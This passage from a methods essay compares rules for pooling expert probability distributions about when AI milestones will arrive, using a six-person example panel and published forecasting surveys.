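Errors on short-range AI forecasts can help check whether spreads are wide enough. The panel run by Murphy and colleagues, for example, has forecast a mathematics benchmark score for the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031, so some of its errors will be known long before any distant milestone arrives. If the experts' ranges turn out much too narrow on such questions, that is a reason to try wider spreads for everyone. But these errors don't show the right width for a date in the 2040s, and forecasts about the same fast-moving technology may all miss in the same direction, as the growth forecasts for 2020 did.

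A Bayesian model is worth using in a large survey where many people gave ranges. In a panel of six, its output mostly reflects the analyst's assumptions, which are easier to see in a simple calculation.

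## Choosing a rule for combining the distributions

Once all six respondents have full curves, the analyst has to turn them into one. The linear pool averages the probabilities at each date, the logarithmic pool multiplies the densities, quantile averaging averages the dates at each probability, and the median pool takes the middle answer. With equal weights and the borrowed spread for E and F, they give these results:

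| Rule | Chance by year 3 | Chance by year 10 | Even-odds date | 10–90% range | Chance of taking over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 7.3% | 40% | 13.7 years | 3.5 to 63 years | 14% |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.9% | 44% | 11.3 years | 4.3 to 30 years | 2.4% |
| Quantile averaging (log years) | 2.6% | 33% | 14.3 years | 5.1 to 40 years | 6.1% |
| Median pool | 3.1% | 29% | 15.9 years | 5.3 to 44 years | 7.4% |

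The two pools' median dates are less than five years apart, but the chance of waiting more than 50 years is almost six times as high under the linear pool as under the logarithmic pool.

Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, note that no pooling rule is universally accepted or best in every setting. An analyst can choose the pooled distribution that lies closest to all the individual ones, but the result depends on how the analyst measures distance. For example, using squared differences between densities leads to the arithmetic average, while another common measure leads to the harmonic average.

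### Averaging the probabilities

The linear pool is

F(*t*) = *w*₁F₁(*t*) + … + *w*ₙFₙ(*t*)

where Fᵢ(*t*) is respondent *i*'s probability that the milestone has come by year *t*, and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. It describes what an analyst should believe if she picks one respondent at random and adopts that person's distribution. It also gives the same figure for year 10 whether she pools whole curves or only the six answers for that year, which is not true of every rule.

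No single respondent can rule out an outcome under this rule. If one of six respondents gives an event no chance, the pooled probability can still be as high as 83%. Point masses also have a limited effect, because each one adds a jump to the pooled distribution without changing the other five respondents' curves.

The linear pool's best-known fault is that it makes good forecasters look too unsure. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove that if all the respondents' distributions have the right width and they sometimes differ, the linear pool is too wide. Over many events, the probabilities a calibrated forecaster gave to each event happening by the time it did are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The pool's probability for each event is the average of the forecasters' probabilities, and averages bunch towards the middle, so outcomes land in the centre of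 the pooled distribution too often and in its tails too rarely.

The linear pool's ranges can be much too wide. For example, a quantity might be the sum of two independent parts, where each of two forecasters knows one part and has a well-calibrated forecast of the other. Each forecaster's 80% range then contains the truth 80% of the time, while the linear pool's 80% range contains it 96% of the time.

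Real forecasters are seldom this well calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan think the extra width helps explain why linear pools do well in practice, because the individual distributions are often too narrow. Some widening would have improved the ranges of the executives and students who missed so often. But the added width would match the narrowness only by luck, and no choice of weights can correct a linear pool when everybody's range is already too wide.

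### Multiplying the densities

The logarithmic pool is

f(*t*) = *c* × f₁(*t*)^*w*₁ × … × fₙ(*t*)^*w*ₙ

where fᵢ is respondent *i*'s density and the constant *c* makes the total probability equal 1. For a yes/no event with equal weights, it reduces to the geometric mean of odds. Someone who says 90% gives odds of 9 to 1, and someone who says 50% gives odds of 1 to 1. The geometric mean is 3 to 1, or 75%, where the plain average is 70%.

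The main attraction of taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds is that the analyst gets the same result whether she pools the forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose one expert gives an event a 10% probability and another gives it 50%, and then evidence appears that both consider nine times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. The experts update to 50% and 90%, and the geometric mean of their new odds is 3 to 1, or 75%. If the analyst pools first, she gets 25%, and updating on the same evidence raises that to 75%. Plain averaging gives 70% if she pools after the update and 79% if she pools before it.

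This property, called *external Bayesianity*, holds because updating multiplies every density by the same likelihood and the weights add up to 1, so the pool contains that likelihood exactly once. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues give this proof in *Combining probability distributions: Extending the logarithmic pooling approach* and cite an earlier result that no other pooling rule has the property.

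Multiplication also gives confident people more influence. With lognormal curves, each person's influence on the pooled centre is proportional to 1/*s*², where *s* is the log standard deviation. A, who has the narrowest range, gets 32% of the influence and D gets 8%, though both have the same nominal weight. This is why the rule gives the earliest even-odds date. A's extra influence is justified only if her narrow range reflects better knowledge rather than overconfidence.

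The logarithmic pool can also give two answers to the same question. Pooling the six densities and reading off the cumulative probability at year 10 gives 44%. Treating "by year 10" as a yes/no event and taking the geometric mean of the six odds gives 37%. Both are calculated correctly, so an analyst who uses this rule has to say which version she applied.

Logarithmic pooling fails when experts' forecasts are entered as point masses. If E alone puts all her probability on year 6, every other date has zero density for her and therefore in the pool, so her "about six years" determines the result regardless of the other five forecasts. If F also puts everything on year 30, no date has positive density for both of them, and the pool can't be normalised. Giving each of them the same tiny spread doesn't help, because the pool then puts almost all its probability near 13.4 years, the geometric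 mean of 6 and 30, which neither of them named.

### Averaging the dates

Quantile averaging works sideways. For each probability *p*, the analyst averages the dates at which the respondents reach it:

Q(*p*) = *w*₁Q₁(*p*) + … + *w*ₙQₙ(*p*)

It is usually better to average the logarithms of waiting times and convert back. The panel's medians then give a geometric mean of 14.3 years. The rule needs no fitted curves if everyone answered at the same probabilities. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) suggests that many people use it because they want to summarise answers without adding assumptions.

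The pool's centre is roughly the average of the respondents' centres, and its width is roughly the average of their widths. The width doesn't depend on how far apart the respondents are. If D's median were 400 years instead of 40, with the same log spread, the pool's 90% date would still be 2.8 times the pool's median.

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl and colleagues, 2013) compares the two averages directly. They have the same mean, and the averaged quantiles always have the lower variance. (This holds on whichever scale the analyst averages, so with log years it is the mean of the logarithms that agrees.)

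Point masses narrow the result further, because a person with no spread lowers the average spread. If E and F are treated as certain, the panel's 10–90% range is 7.2 to 28 years. If they are given a borrowed spread, it is 5.1 to 40 years. The centre is 14.3 years in both cases, so a reader who sees only the central estimate can't tell that the range has narrowed.

Averaging raw years instead of logarithms creates a different problem, because a few very large answers can determine the average. The panel's range becomes 6.2 to 60 years, and D's 160 years accounts for almost half of the sum used to calculate the upper figure. The effect can be much larger in a real survey. For a 50% chance of FAOL, Adamczewski reports a median answer of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000. For a 90% chance, the median is 100 years and the mean is about a million.

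Suppose D changes his answer to "never" and the analyst enters it as 100 million years. The average of the six raw medians becomes about 17 million years. Averaging log years and converting back gives 167 years, which is still far from any of the other five medians. The linear pool's even-odds date only moves from 13.7 to 15.1 years, and the median pool's doesn't move. If the analyst enters "never" as infinity instead, both averages become infinite.

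### Taking the middle answer

The median pool takes the median of the respondents' probabilities at each date. With an odd number of respondents, taking the median of their dates at each probability gives the same curve.

To see why, take five people, a date *t* and a probability *p*. The median probability at *t* is at least *p* exactly when three or more of the five give a probability of at least *p* by *t*. A person does so exactly when the date at which she reaches *p* is *t* or earlier. So the median probability at *t* is at least *p* exactly when three or more of these dates are *t* or earlier, which means that the median date is *t* or earlier.

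When a panel has an even number of experts, the median of their probabilities and the median of their dates can give different curves, because each median is usually computed by averaging the two middle values. Among the six medians, the middle dates are 12 and 20 years, which average 16, while averaging the two middle probabilities gives a curve that reaches 50% at 15.9 years. The gap is wider at 10%, where the two methods give 6 and 5.3 years. With only two experts, the median is the linear pool if the analyst averages probabilities and quantile averaging if the analyst averages dates. An analyst who wants exact agreement can use the lower of the two middle probabilities and the later of the two middle dates.

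Strange answers have little effect on the median pool, which is both its main strength and its main weakness. If A and E both raised their chance for year 3 to 60%, the median pool would stay at 3.1%, whether they were cranks or well-informed people giving the same warning.

Reading E's and F's numbers literally changes the median pool more in some years than in others. At year 10 the result is 29% either way, because E was already above the middle of the panel and F below it. At year 3 it falls from 3.1% to 0.6%, because E moves from the top of the order to the bottom. The literal reading also makes the curve jump from 4% to 13% at year 6.

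A trimmed pool is a compromise. At each date, the analyst might drop the highest and lowest probabilities and average the rest, which gives 35% by year 10 for this panel. Taylor and Meng describe trimming as a flexible way to control the width of the pooled distribution, but someone still has to decide how much to trim.

### Capping the extreme answers

The odds for 0% are zero, so a single 0% forecast makes the geometric mean of the odds zero. A single 100% forecast makes it infinite. If one respondent says 0% and another says 100%, the mean is undefined. This happens with E and F for every date between years 6 and 30 if the analyst takes their numbers literally.

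Adamczewski ran into this problem with the AI Impacts data. For nearly every year, many of the respondents' fitted curves were so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounded them to exactly 0 or 1, which made the pooled probability 0 or 1 as well.

One way out is to cap the answers, which statisticians call *winsorizing*. The analyst chooses a limit, such as 1%, and replaces everything below 1% with 1% and everything above 99% with 99%. But the limit then does much of the forecasting. Suppose one person says 0% and another says 50%:

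| Lowest probability allowed | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 25% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

The plain average is 25%, the same as with a 10% cap. The match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen here, but Adamczewski found something similar in the real data. He tried several caps and compared the results by eye. For both HLMI and FAOL, averaging probabilities gave roughly the same curve as averaging odds with a cap of about 1 in 10.

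Adamczewski objects to the plain average because it in effect ignores the difference between 10% and anything smaller. Half of the respondents were asked for their 10% and 90% years, and it would be odd to ask for those probabilities and then treat them as too extreme to trust. The complaint is fair, but the geometric mean can't distinguish someone who has good reason to say 0.1% from someone who typed a zero without much thought, and a 15-minute survey will have plenty of the second kind. Adamczewski doesn't recommend capped odds for a headline result, because the choice of cap is so subjective and changes the result so much.

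### Rival models or considered views

The choice between probabilities and odds depends largely on what the analyst thinks the respondents know.

Suppose the experts use different models, exactly one of which is right, and the analyst can't tell which. The probability of the event is then the average of the models' probabilities, weighted by the chance that each model is right. This is the linear pool, and no other rule gives the correct answer. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends averaging for a case like this, in which one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the reader doesn't know whom to trust. The average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

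The rival-models view also explains the 79% that plain averaging gave when the analyst pooled before seeing the evidence. Suppose the evidence had a 90% chance of appearing if the event was coming and a 10% chance otherwise. The expert who gave the event a 10% chance should then have given the evidence an 18% chance, and the expert who gave the event 50% should have given the evidence 50%. Seeing the evidence is therefore a reason to trust the second expert more, which equal weights would ignore. If the analyst changes the weights from even to 26% and 74%, in proportion to these probabilities, the average of the updated opinions is 79%.

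The two rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose the choice is between a sure gain of 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with a probability that one expert puts at 10% and the other at 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 under the plain average, which makes it clearly better than the sure gain, but only about 5 under the geometric mean of odds, which makes it worse. If the second expert lowered her estimate to one in a billion, the gamble would be worth almost nothing under the geometric mean, even though there would still be a decent chance that the first expert is right.

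Now suppose that both experts have heard each other's arguments, allowed for the chance that their own models are wrong, and still give 10% and 0.1%. The sceptic needs strong evidence to justify 0.1% at that point, and she may have seen something that the other expert hasn't. Her evidence has little effect on a plain average, since replacing her 0.1% with 1% only moves the pool from 5.05% to 5.5%. The same change moves the geometric mean from 1.0% to 3.2%, which seems more appropriate if her estimate does rest on strong evidence.

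Experts often take very small probabilities straight from a calculation, without allowing for the chance that the calculation is wrong. When an expert reports one in a trillion, the analyst has usually learned something about her model but very little about how likely the event is.

Forecasts of AI dates fall somewhere between these cases. A and D may disagree mainly about whether current methods are enough, and one of them must be wrong about that. But a researcher who has followed the debate and set her 90% date 160 years away has already allowed for some chance of being wrong. The first description seems closer to the forecasts that a survey of busy people collects. Few respondents in the AI Impacts survey had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human machines, so their tails probably aren't considered judgments.

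In some cases, every kind of average gives the wrong answer. For example, suppose three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each gives a 50% probability that the third player will win. Any average of their forecasts is 50%, but the third player is certain to win. Either of the first two would have said 0% if they held the king, so the third player must have it.

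If the first player does hold the king, she says 0% and the second player says 50%. The geometric mean of odds now gives 0%, which is right, while the plain average gives 25%. So a rule can be right for one deal of the cards and wrong for the next, and you can't tell from the forecasts alone which deal it is. The game is contrived, because the players' information fits together unusually neatly, but it shows that the correct way to pool forecasts depends on how the respondents' information overlaps.

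Gneiting and Ranjan point out that, ideally, one would combine the information behind the forecasts rather than the forecasts themselves. That is rarely possible, because experts can't always say where an intuition came from. With a panel of six, an analyst can at least ask for reasons. If C and F rely on the same argument about hardware costs, that matters more than the choice between two kinds of mean.

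### What the accuracy tests found

Quantile averaging did poorly in its largest test on expert panels. Cooke used 49 studies in which a total of 530 experts had given quantiles for 580 quantities in their own fields with known true values. For each study, he built an equally weighted linear pool and a quantile average, and tested whether the true values fell between the pooled quantiles about as often as they should. At the 5% level, he rejected the linear pool in 2 studies and the quantile average in 28, 15 of them even at the 0.1% level.

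Two rejections in 49 is about what chance would produce for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Most of the studies had only 10 to 16 test quantities, however, so a moderately miscalibrated pool could easily have passed. The linear pool was also less informative than the quantile average, averaging 0.49 against 1.03 on Cooke's measure of how informative a distribution is. Only 140 of the 530 individual experts, or 26%, would have passed the same 5% test, and averaging narrow ranges gives another narrow range.

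By contrast, Lichtendahl and colleagues found evidence in favour of averaging quantiles when they tested both averages on probability forecasts of growth and inflation from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters.

Both results can be true. Inflation a year ahead is a familiar quantity, and the forecasters' averaged distributions contained the outcome more often than they should have, so they could be narrowed somewhat. Cooke's experts, by contrast, were mostly overconfident. Forecasts of a distant AI milestone look more like Cooke's cases, with large disagreements and ranges that are probably too narrow, though this comparison is an informed guess.

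The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined forecasts from many teams, adopted quantile averaging, and this is sometimes cited in support of the method. According to Cooke, the Hub's choice is evidence that the method is popular but doesn't show that averaging probabilities would have done worse.

The evidence for averaging odds comes almost entirely from yes/no questions. In a test with about 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions, the geometric mean of odds beat both the plain average and the median. An older experiment, with 11 groups of four people and 100 trivia questions, found little difference, but its probabilities stayed between 5% and 95%, where the geometric mean of odds and the plain average are usually close.

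The table below shows average errors on a larger sample, 847 resolved yes/no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Half of the questions had 78 or more forecasters. Lower is better in every column. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and the log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

| Rule | Brier score, recent forecasts count more | Log score, recent forecasts count more | Brier score, equal weights |
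|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 |
| Plain average | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 |

Averaging odds performs best, but its advantage is smaller than the gain from giving recent forecasts more weight. The plain average with this weighting has a better Brier score (0.122) than the geometric mean without it (0.130). On a later set of 330 questions, the order was the same and the gaps were smaller, with scores of 0.090, 0.091 and 0.094.

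The Metaculus comparison is weak evidence about how to pool a survey of AI dates. Its probabilities ran from 1% to 99%, so no forecaster could pull the geometric mean to zero by answering zero. Metaculus forecasters also get regular feedback and can revise their forecasts as news comes in, whereas people who fill in a survey about 2060 get no feedback and no chance to revise. Giving a good probability for a single event is also a different task from giving a good distribution over a century of possible dates.

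The linear pool is the most defensible default for the six-person panel. It can handle zeros, "never" answers and point values, and its tendency to be too wide counteracts the respondents' tendency to be too narrow. The median pool is a useful check when a few answers look odd. Adamczewski chose it for his own summary of the AI Impacts data, partly because it conveniently gives the same curve from dates and probabilities, but he rated his confidence that this was an improvement as "very low". The logarithmic pool is suitable only when the analyst has some reason to trust the respondents' confidence.

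### Performance weights and extremising

The comparisons so far have assumed equal weights. If the respondents have track records, an analyst can do better by giving more weight to those who have performed well. In Cooke's approach, each expert answers about ten seed questions, and her weight depends on how well her ranges matched the true values and how informative they were. Over the 49 studies, the weighted linear pool failed the 5% test 3 times and was about twice as informative as the equally weighted one. It had the best combined score in 40 studies.

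That comparison overstates the method's performance, because Cooke set the weights and scored the pools on the same questions. The weights are also useful only to the extent that the seed questions resemble the real one. A panelist may be excellent at predicting next year's benchmark scores but have no special insight into the 2050s.

*Extremising* corrects underconfidence in a pooled forecast by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds and each finds separate evidence that justifies 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone with both pieces of evidence should give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, but any average of the two forecasts is still 80%. Squaring the pooled odds gives the right answer here. If both forecasters had relied on the same article, though, the right power would be 1, because squaring the odds would count the article twice.

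The best power therefore depends on the panel and can be found only from past outcomes. In the geopolitics test, the best values ranged from about 1.2 to 3.9, and extremised odds beat all the simpler averages. On the 847 Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 improved the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.115 but worsened the log score from 0.370 to 0.386. Part of the benefit seems to have come from early years when the platform's forecasters were underconfident as a group. They have since become better calibrated.

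Gneiting and Ranjan study more flexible corrections, including one that passes the linear pool through an adjustable curve to make it narrower or wider. These need just as much data. Applied to a distribution of dates, extremising makes the cumulative curve steeper around its median, which narrows the range. If the experts' ranges are already too narrow, that would move the pool in the wrong direction. Until a panel has a reasonable number of resolved forecasts on similar questions, the analyst should weight everyone equally and leave the odds unadjusted.

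## How disagreement among respondents changes the pool

The linear pool gives the six-person panel a 10–90% range of 3.5 to 63 years, so the late end is 18 times the early end. For D, the least certain respondent, the ratio is 16. The pooled range is wider than any respondent's range because it combines each respondent's uncertainty with the differences between their central dates.

### Splitting the variance

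An exact formula separates the two sources using the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

Drawing a date from a linear pool is the same as picking respondent *i* with probability *w*ᵢ and then drawing a date from her distribution. Let *x* be the logarithm of that date, and let *μ*ᵢ and *σ*ᵢ² be the mean and variance of *x* under respondent *i*'s own distribution. The pool's mean, *μ*, is the weighted average of the *μ*ᵢ. The distance from *x* to the pool's mean has two parts:

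*x* − *μ* = (*x* − *μ*ᵢ) + (*μ*ᵢ − *μ*)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (*x* − *μ*ᵢ)² + (*μ*ᵢ − *μ*)² + 2(*x* − *μ*ᵢ)(*μ*ᵢ − *μ*). Now average over respondent *i*'s distribution. The first term becomes *σ*ᵢ², the second stays as it is, and the third vanishes because *x* equals *μ*ᵢ on average. Averaging over the respondents then gives

Variance of the pool = Σ *w*ᵢ*σ*ᵢ² + Σ *w*ᵢ(*μ*ᵢ − *μ*)²

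The first sum is the average within-respondent uncertainty, and the second is the between-respondent disagreement. Statisticians call this the *law of total variance*.

For a lognormal curve, *μ*ᵢ is the logarithm of the median and *σ*ᵢ is the standard deviation on the log scale. The panel's six medians have a geometric mean of 14.3 years. On the log scale, A's median is 1.05 below that mean, D's is 1.03 above it, and the average squared distance for all six is 0.60. The variances *σ*ᵢ² for A to D are 0.29, 0.73, 0.51 and 1.17. The other two variances depend on how the analyst treats the two respondents who gave single numbers.

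| Treatment of single numbers | Within respondents | Disagreement | Total | Share from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave E and F out | 0.68 | 0.58 | 1.25 | 46% |
| Take E and F literally | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.05 | 57% |
| Give E and F a borrowed spread | 0.68 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 47% |
| Reduce all six to their medians | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 100% |

Treating E's and F's single numbers as certain makes disagreement look like the larger source of the pool's spread, although nobody's central date has changed. If everyone gives only a single number, disagreement is the only source of spread in a linear pool that takes these numbers literally. Six people who all said "about 15 years" would produce a pool with no uncertainty, even if each of them was guessing.

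With lognormal curves, disagreement among the respondents' medians does not widen the pool produced by quantile averaging. The pool's log standard deviation is the average of the six individual ones, 0.81, which gives a variance of 0.65. By contrast, moving D's median from 40 to 400 years would raise the linear pool's variance from 1.28 to 2.80. If all six respondents give only single numbers, quantile averaging returns a single value, 14.3 years, with no spread.

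The shares also depend on the scale. When the variance is calculated in years instead of logarithms, disagreement makes up only 18% of the panel's variance, because D's long tail accounts for about four-fifths of the within-respondent part. Any probability of "never" makes the variance infinite on either scale. Someone comparing two published decompositions should therefore check which scale each one used and how it handled very late answers.

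### The same split for probabilities

One way to avoid the problem with "never" is to take a yes/no question, such as whether the milestone will arrive by year 10, and split the uncertainty about it into the respondents' own uncertainty and their disagreement. For a probability *p*, the variance of the outcome is *p*(1 − *p*), so the panel's pooled probability of 40% gives 0.240. The respondents' own values of *p*(1 − *p*) average 0.140, and the variance of their six probabilities is 0.100, which add up to exactly 0.240. This method still works when a respondent gives 30% to "never".

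The variance formula and this one are both special cases of a more general result that Krüger (2026) proves in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*. The result applies to *kernel scores*, a family of scoring rules that includes squared error, the Brier score and the continuous ranked probability score, which is commonly used for whole distributions. Krüger defines a forecast's uncertainty as the score it would get on average if it were correct. The linear pool's uncertainty then equals the respondents' average uncertainty plus the average distance between their distributions and the pool. When the score covers whole distributions, two people with the same median but different spreads also count as disagreeing. The variance formula would not capture this difference.

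Krüger also shows that disagreement is exactly the amount by which the pool's score beats the respondents' average score. In the panel's case, if the milestone comes by year 10, the six respondents have an average Brier score of 0.459 and the pool has 0.359. If it doesn't come, the scores are 0.261 and 0.161. The pool is better by 0.100 either way, so the analyst knows the size of the gain before knowing the outcome. (This doesn't make a divided panel better than a united one, since its members may be less accurate to begin with.)

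### Whether the extra width belongs there

Disagreement among respondents widens the distribution of a linear pool and makes the pool more accurate than its average member. If the respondents already describe their own uncertainty correctly, the pool becomes wider while its errors become smaller.

In the earlier example, a quantity is the sum of two independent parts, and each of two forecasters knows one part. If each part has a variance of 1, each forecaster correctly gives a distribution with a variance of 1. With equal weights, the disagreement term is a quarter of the squared gap between their central forecasts, which follows from the two-forecaster formula in Knüppel and Krüger (2021). This term averages 0.5 here, so disagreement raises the pool's average variance from 1 to 1.5. But it also lowers the average squared error from 1 to 0.5, because the average of the two central forecasts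 misses by only half the sum of the two parts. The difference between the pool's variance and its squared error is therefore twice the disagreement on average, and Krüger proves that this holds for every kernel score when the respondents' uncertainty is right on average.

Knüppel and Krüger, in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, conclude that analysts should remove the disagreement term. In their *centred* linear pool, the analyst moves every distribution to the common mean before averaging. They found that this pool did better than the ordinary linear pool in simulations and on inflation forecasts. For the six-person panel, centring on the log scale gives a 10–90% range of 5.1 to 40 years, much like quantile averaging, and lowers the chance by year 3 from 7.3% to 3.0%. Centring doesn't remove all of the excess width. In the two-part example, the variance is still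 1 when it should be 0.5.

Centring makes sense only if the respondents' own ranges are wide enough, and for AI dates they probably aren't. Keeping the disagreement raises the panel's variance from 0.68 to 1.28, equivalent to stretching an average respondent's range by a factor of 1.4 on the log scale. The financial executives whose ranges contained the outcome 36% of the time would have needed a factor of about 2.7. If AI researchers are even half as overconfident as that, keeping the disagreement doesn't make the pooled range too wide. An analyst should keep it for distant milestones, and consider removing it for a panel whose past ranges have been well calibrated.

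### What AI panels show

Murphy and colleagues applied the variance formula to all the questions that let their 339 experts express uncertainty. The experts' own uncertainty made up the 49% mentioned earlier, and disagreement made up the rest.

Most of those questions asked for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's quantiles by least squares, using a beta distribution for quantities with limits on both sides, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with a limit on one side. They then combined the curves in a linear pool, weighted to correct for which kinds of expert had responded. They removed an expert's answer to a question if its quantiles were out of order, and moved impossible values, such as a share above 100%, to the nearest limit. These and similar checks affected less than 1% of forecasts. Where they had asked only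 for a central estimate, they built no pool. None of these rules covers people like E and F, who give one number when the others give several.

The 49% depends on the fitted tails, because half of each expert's probability lies outside the two outer quantiles. Suppose an expert's quartiles are 10%, 15% and 20%. A flat distribution through those points has a variance of 33, a bell curve has 55, and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, has 104. If the experts' true variances were twice the fitted ones, their own uncertainty would account for 66% of the pool's variance instead of 49%. Murphy and colleagues warn that the results may be less reliable in the tails, and they also report simpler ranges. For the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the middle half of the pool runs from 7% to 35%. The middle half of the experts' medians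 runs from 9% to 30%, and the typical expert's middle half runs from 9% to 28%.

In a second survey, disagreement was usually a much smaller part of the total. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI industry and policy professionals, superforecasters and the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Respondents forecast economic outcomes both overall and assuming "rapid" AI progress up to 2030, so the variance within scenarios can be separated from the variance between them (rapid progress versus anything slower). The table gives the shares for the economists and AI professionals combined.

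| Outcome | Own uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement within a scenario | Differences between scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Labour-force participation, 2030 | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| Labour-force participation, 2050 | 45% | 52% | 4% |

Karger and colleagues conclude from this that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and less about how fast AI will progress. The small values in the right-hand column support this conclusion for 2030. The evidence is weaker for 2050 because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two experts who agree about 2030 but expect very different progress over the next twenty years would count as disagreeing about economic effects. The growth figures also come from distributions cut off at 10% a year, which hides some of the disagreement over explosive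 growth.

Taking the median of each quantile across respondents hides disagreement that a linear pool shows. For growth in 2030 under rapid progress, the medians of the economists' 10% and 90% quantiles were 1.2% and 5.5%, while the same quantiles of their linear pool were 1.2% and 6.4%. Karger and colleagues used medians of this kind for their main results and the pool to show disagreement.

### Disagreement as a gauge of uncertainty

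The evidence suggests that the spread of experts' forecasts often doesn't rise and fall with how uncertain the experts are. When a survey collects only single numbers, their spread may therefore be a poor measure of that uncertainty.

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the AI professionals' typical uncertainty about labour-force participation, within a scenario, was 3.6 percentage points for 2030 and 4.0 for 2050. Over the same interval, their disagreement rose from 1.6 points to 5.4. The superforecasters had almost the same uncertainty for 2050, 4.2 points, but their disagreement was only 2.5. An analyst who saw only central forecasts would have judged the AI professionals to be more than twice as uncertain as the superforecasters, when individually they were about equally unsure. (These standard deviations follow from the published variance shares. The groups are small, with about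 50 and 40 people, and the 2050 calculation dropped roughly a quarter of the AI professionals.)

The share of total uncertainty due to disagreement can rise or fall as forecasts look further ahead. In the panel run by Murphy and colleagues, it rose from 35% to 47% for AI-assisted work hours between the 2025 and 2030 forecasts. For sales of drugs discovered with AI, it fell from 59% in the 2027 forecasts to 52% in those for 2040, so no fixed multiplier would convert disagreement into total uncertainty for both questions.

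The 2019 version of Knüppel and Krüger's paper reports that, under some conditions, disagreement does not help predict how uncertain the forecast later proves to have been. The two-part example shows how this can happen. The forecasters' disagreement depends on the difference between the two parts, while the error of their average depends on the sum. If the parts are independent and follow the same bell curve, the difference does not help predict the size of the sum, so large errors are no more likely when forecasters disagree widely than when they agree closely.

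*Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* points out that the pooled spread can also shift just because an outlying or very uncertain forecaster joins or leaves. D is both, so if D skips next year's survey and nobody else changes their forecast, the panel's total variance will fall from 1.28 to 0.98, with E and F now borrowing their spread from A, B and C alone. The panel would seem more confident only because it had lost its least confident member.

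### When agreement misleads

When respondents rely on the same sources, the disagreement term doesn't measure the errors they share. Suppose each of six central dates has a typical error of 0.82 on the log scale, about the size of the borrowed spread. The table shows what happens as the errors become more alike.

| Correlation between any two people's errors | Expected disagreement | Typical miss of the six-person average |
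|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | Factor of 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | Factor of 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | Factor of 2.2 |

The panel in the last row looks like a firm consensus, but its average is hardly more accurate than one person's guess. The analyst can't tell from the disagreement figure which row applies. The real panel's 0.60 is close to the first row's 0.56, but people whose errors had twice the variance and a correlation of 0.5 would also produce 0.56.

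Krüger shows that if all forecasters are equally accurate on average, the best fixed weights are those that maximize expected disagreement. Suppose three equally accurate people forecast many quantities, and two of them always give identical answers. The best weights are then a half for the third person and a quarter for each of the other two, who together count as one source. Equal weights are best if every pair differs by the same expected amount. Nobody can estimate such weights from six people and one milestone, which is another reason to ask respondents what they based their dates on.

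A narrowly chosen panel produces the same false confidence. Murphy and colleagues asked the experts they invited to recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, a precaution that is practical even for a small panel. The choice of experts clearly could matter, since Karger and colleagues compared their economists with those on the other panel and found that the median probability of rapid AI progress was 10% in one group and 20% in the other. The panels also answered at somewhat different times, so recruitment may explain only part of the gap.

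### When disagreement misleads

Respondents can disagree widely because they interpret the same question differently. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about the share of school hours in which American pupils would use AI teaching tools, after finding that forecasters had read it in opposing ways. In a variance decomposition, those different readings would have appeared as differences of opinion about schools.

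The effect can be large for AI milestones. When asked for the 50% year, the median AI researcher put HLMI 20 years away and FAOL 70 years away, though the two definitions sound much alike. Suppose a vaguely worded question leads half a panel to think of HLMI and half to think of FAOL, and everyone gives the median answer for the milestone they have in mind. The disagreement term is then 0.39, about two-thirds of what the six-person panel shows, even though no two panelists actually disagree. Adding respondents wouldn't help. The analyst has to ask people what would count as reaching the milestone, preferably before they give a date.

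Some disagreement remains however the question is worded. Murphy and colleagues quote two experts who considered the same recent years of AI progress. One thought that progress gave no reason to expect rapid advances in the next five years, and the other thought it made highly autonomous systems plausible. Both understood the question and had the same evidence, so the pool should reflect their disagreement.

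### Two camps

The variance also doesn't show whether opinions spread out evenly or fall into two groups. Suppose three panelists expect a milestone in about 5 years and three expect it in about 60, the same two scenarios that one researcher was torn between earlier. If each panelist's forecast has a log standard deviation of 0.4, disagreement makes up 91% of the variance.

The linear pool reaches 50% at 17 years, although each of the six respondents gives only a 4% chance that the milestone will come between years 10 and 30. The pool also gives that period 4%, so its curve is correct as an average of their views, but its median is misleading because it falls in a period when none of them expects the milestone. Quantile averaging on the log scale has the same median but is more misleading, because it gives years 10 to 30 a probability of 83%. The logarithmic pool gives exactly the same result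 with these curves.

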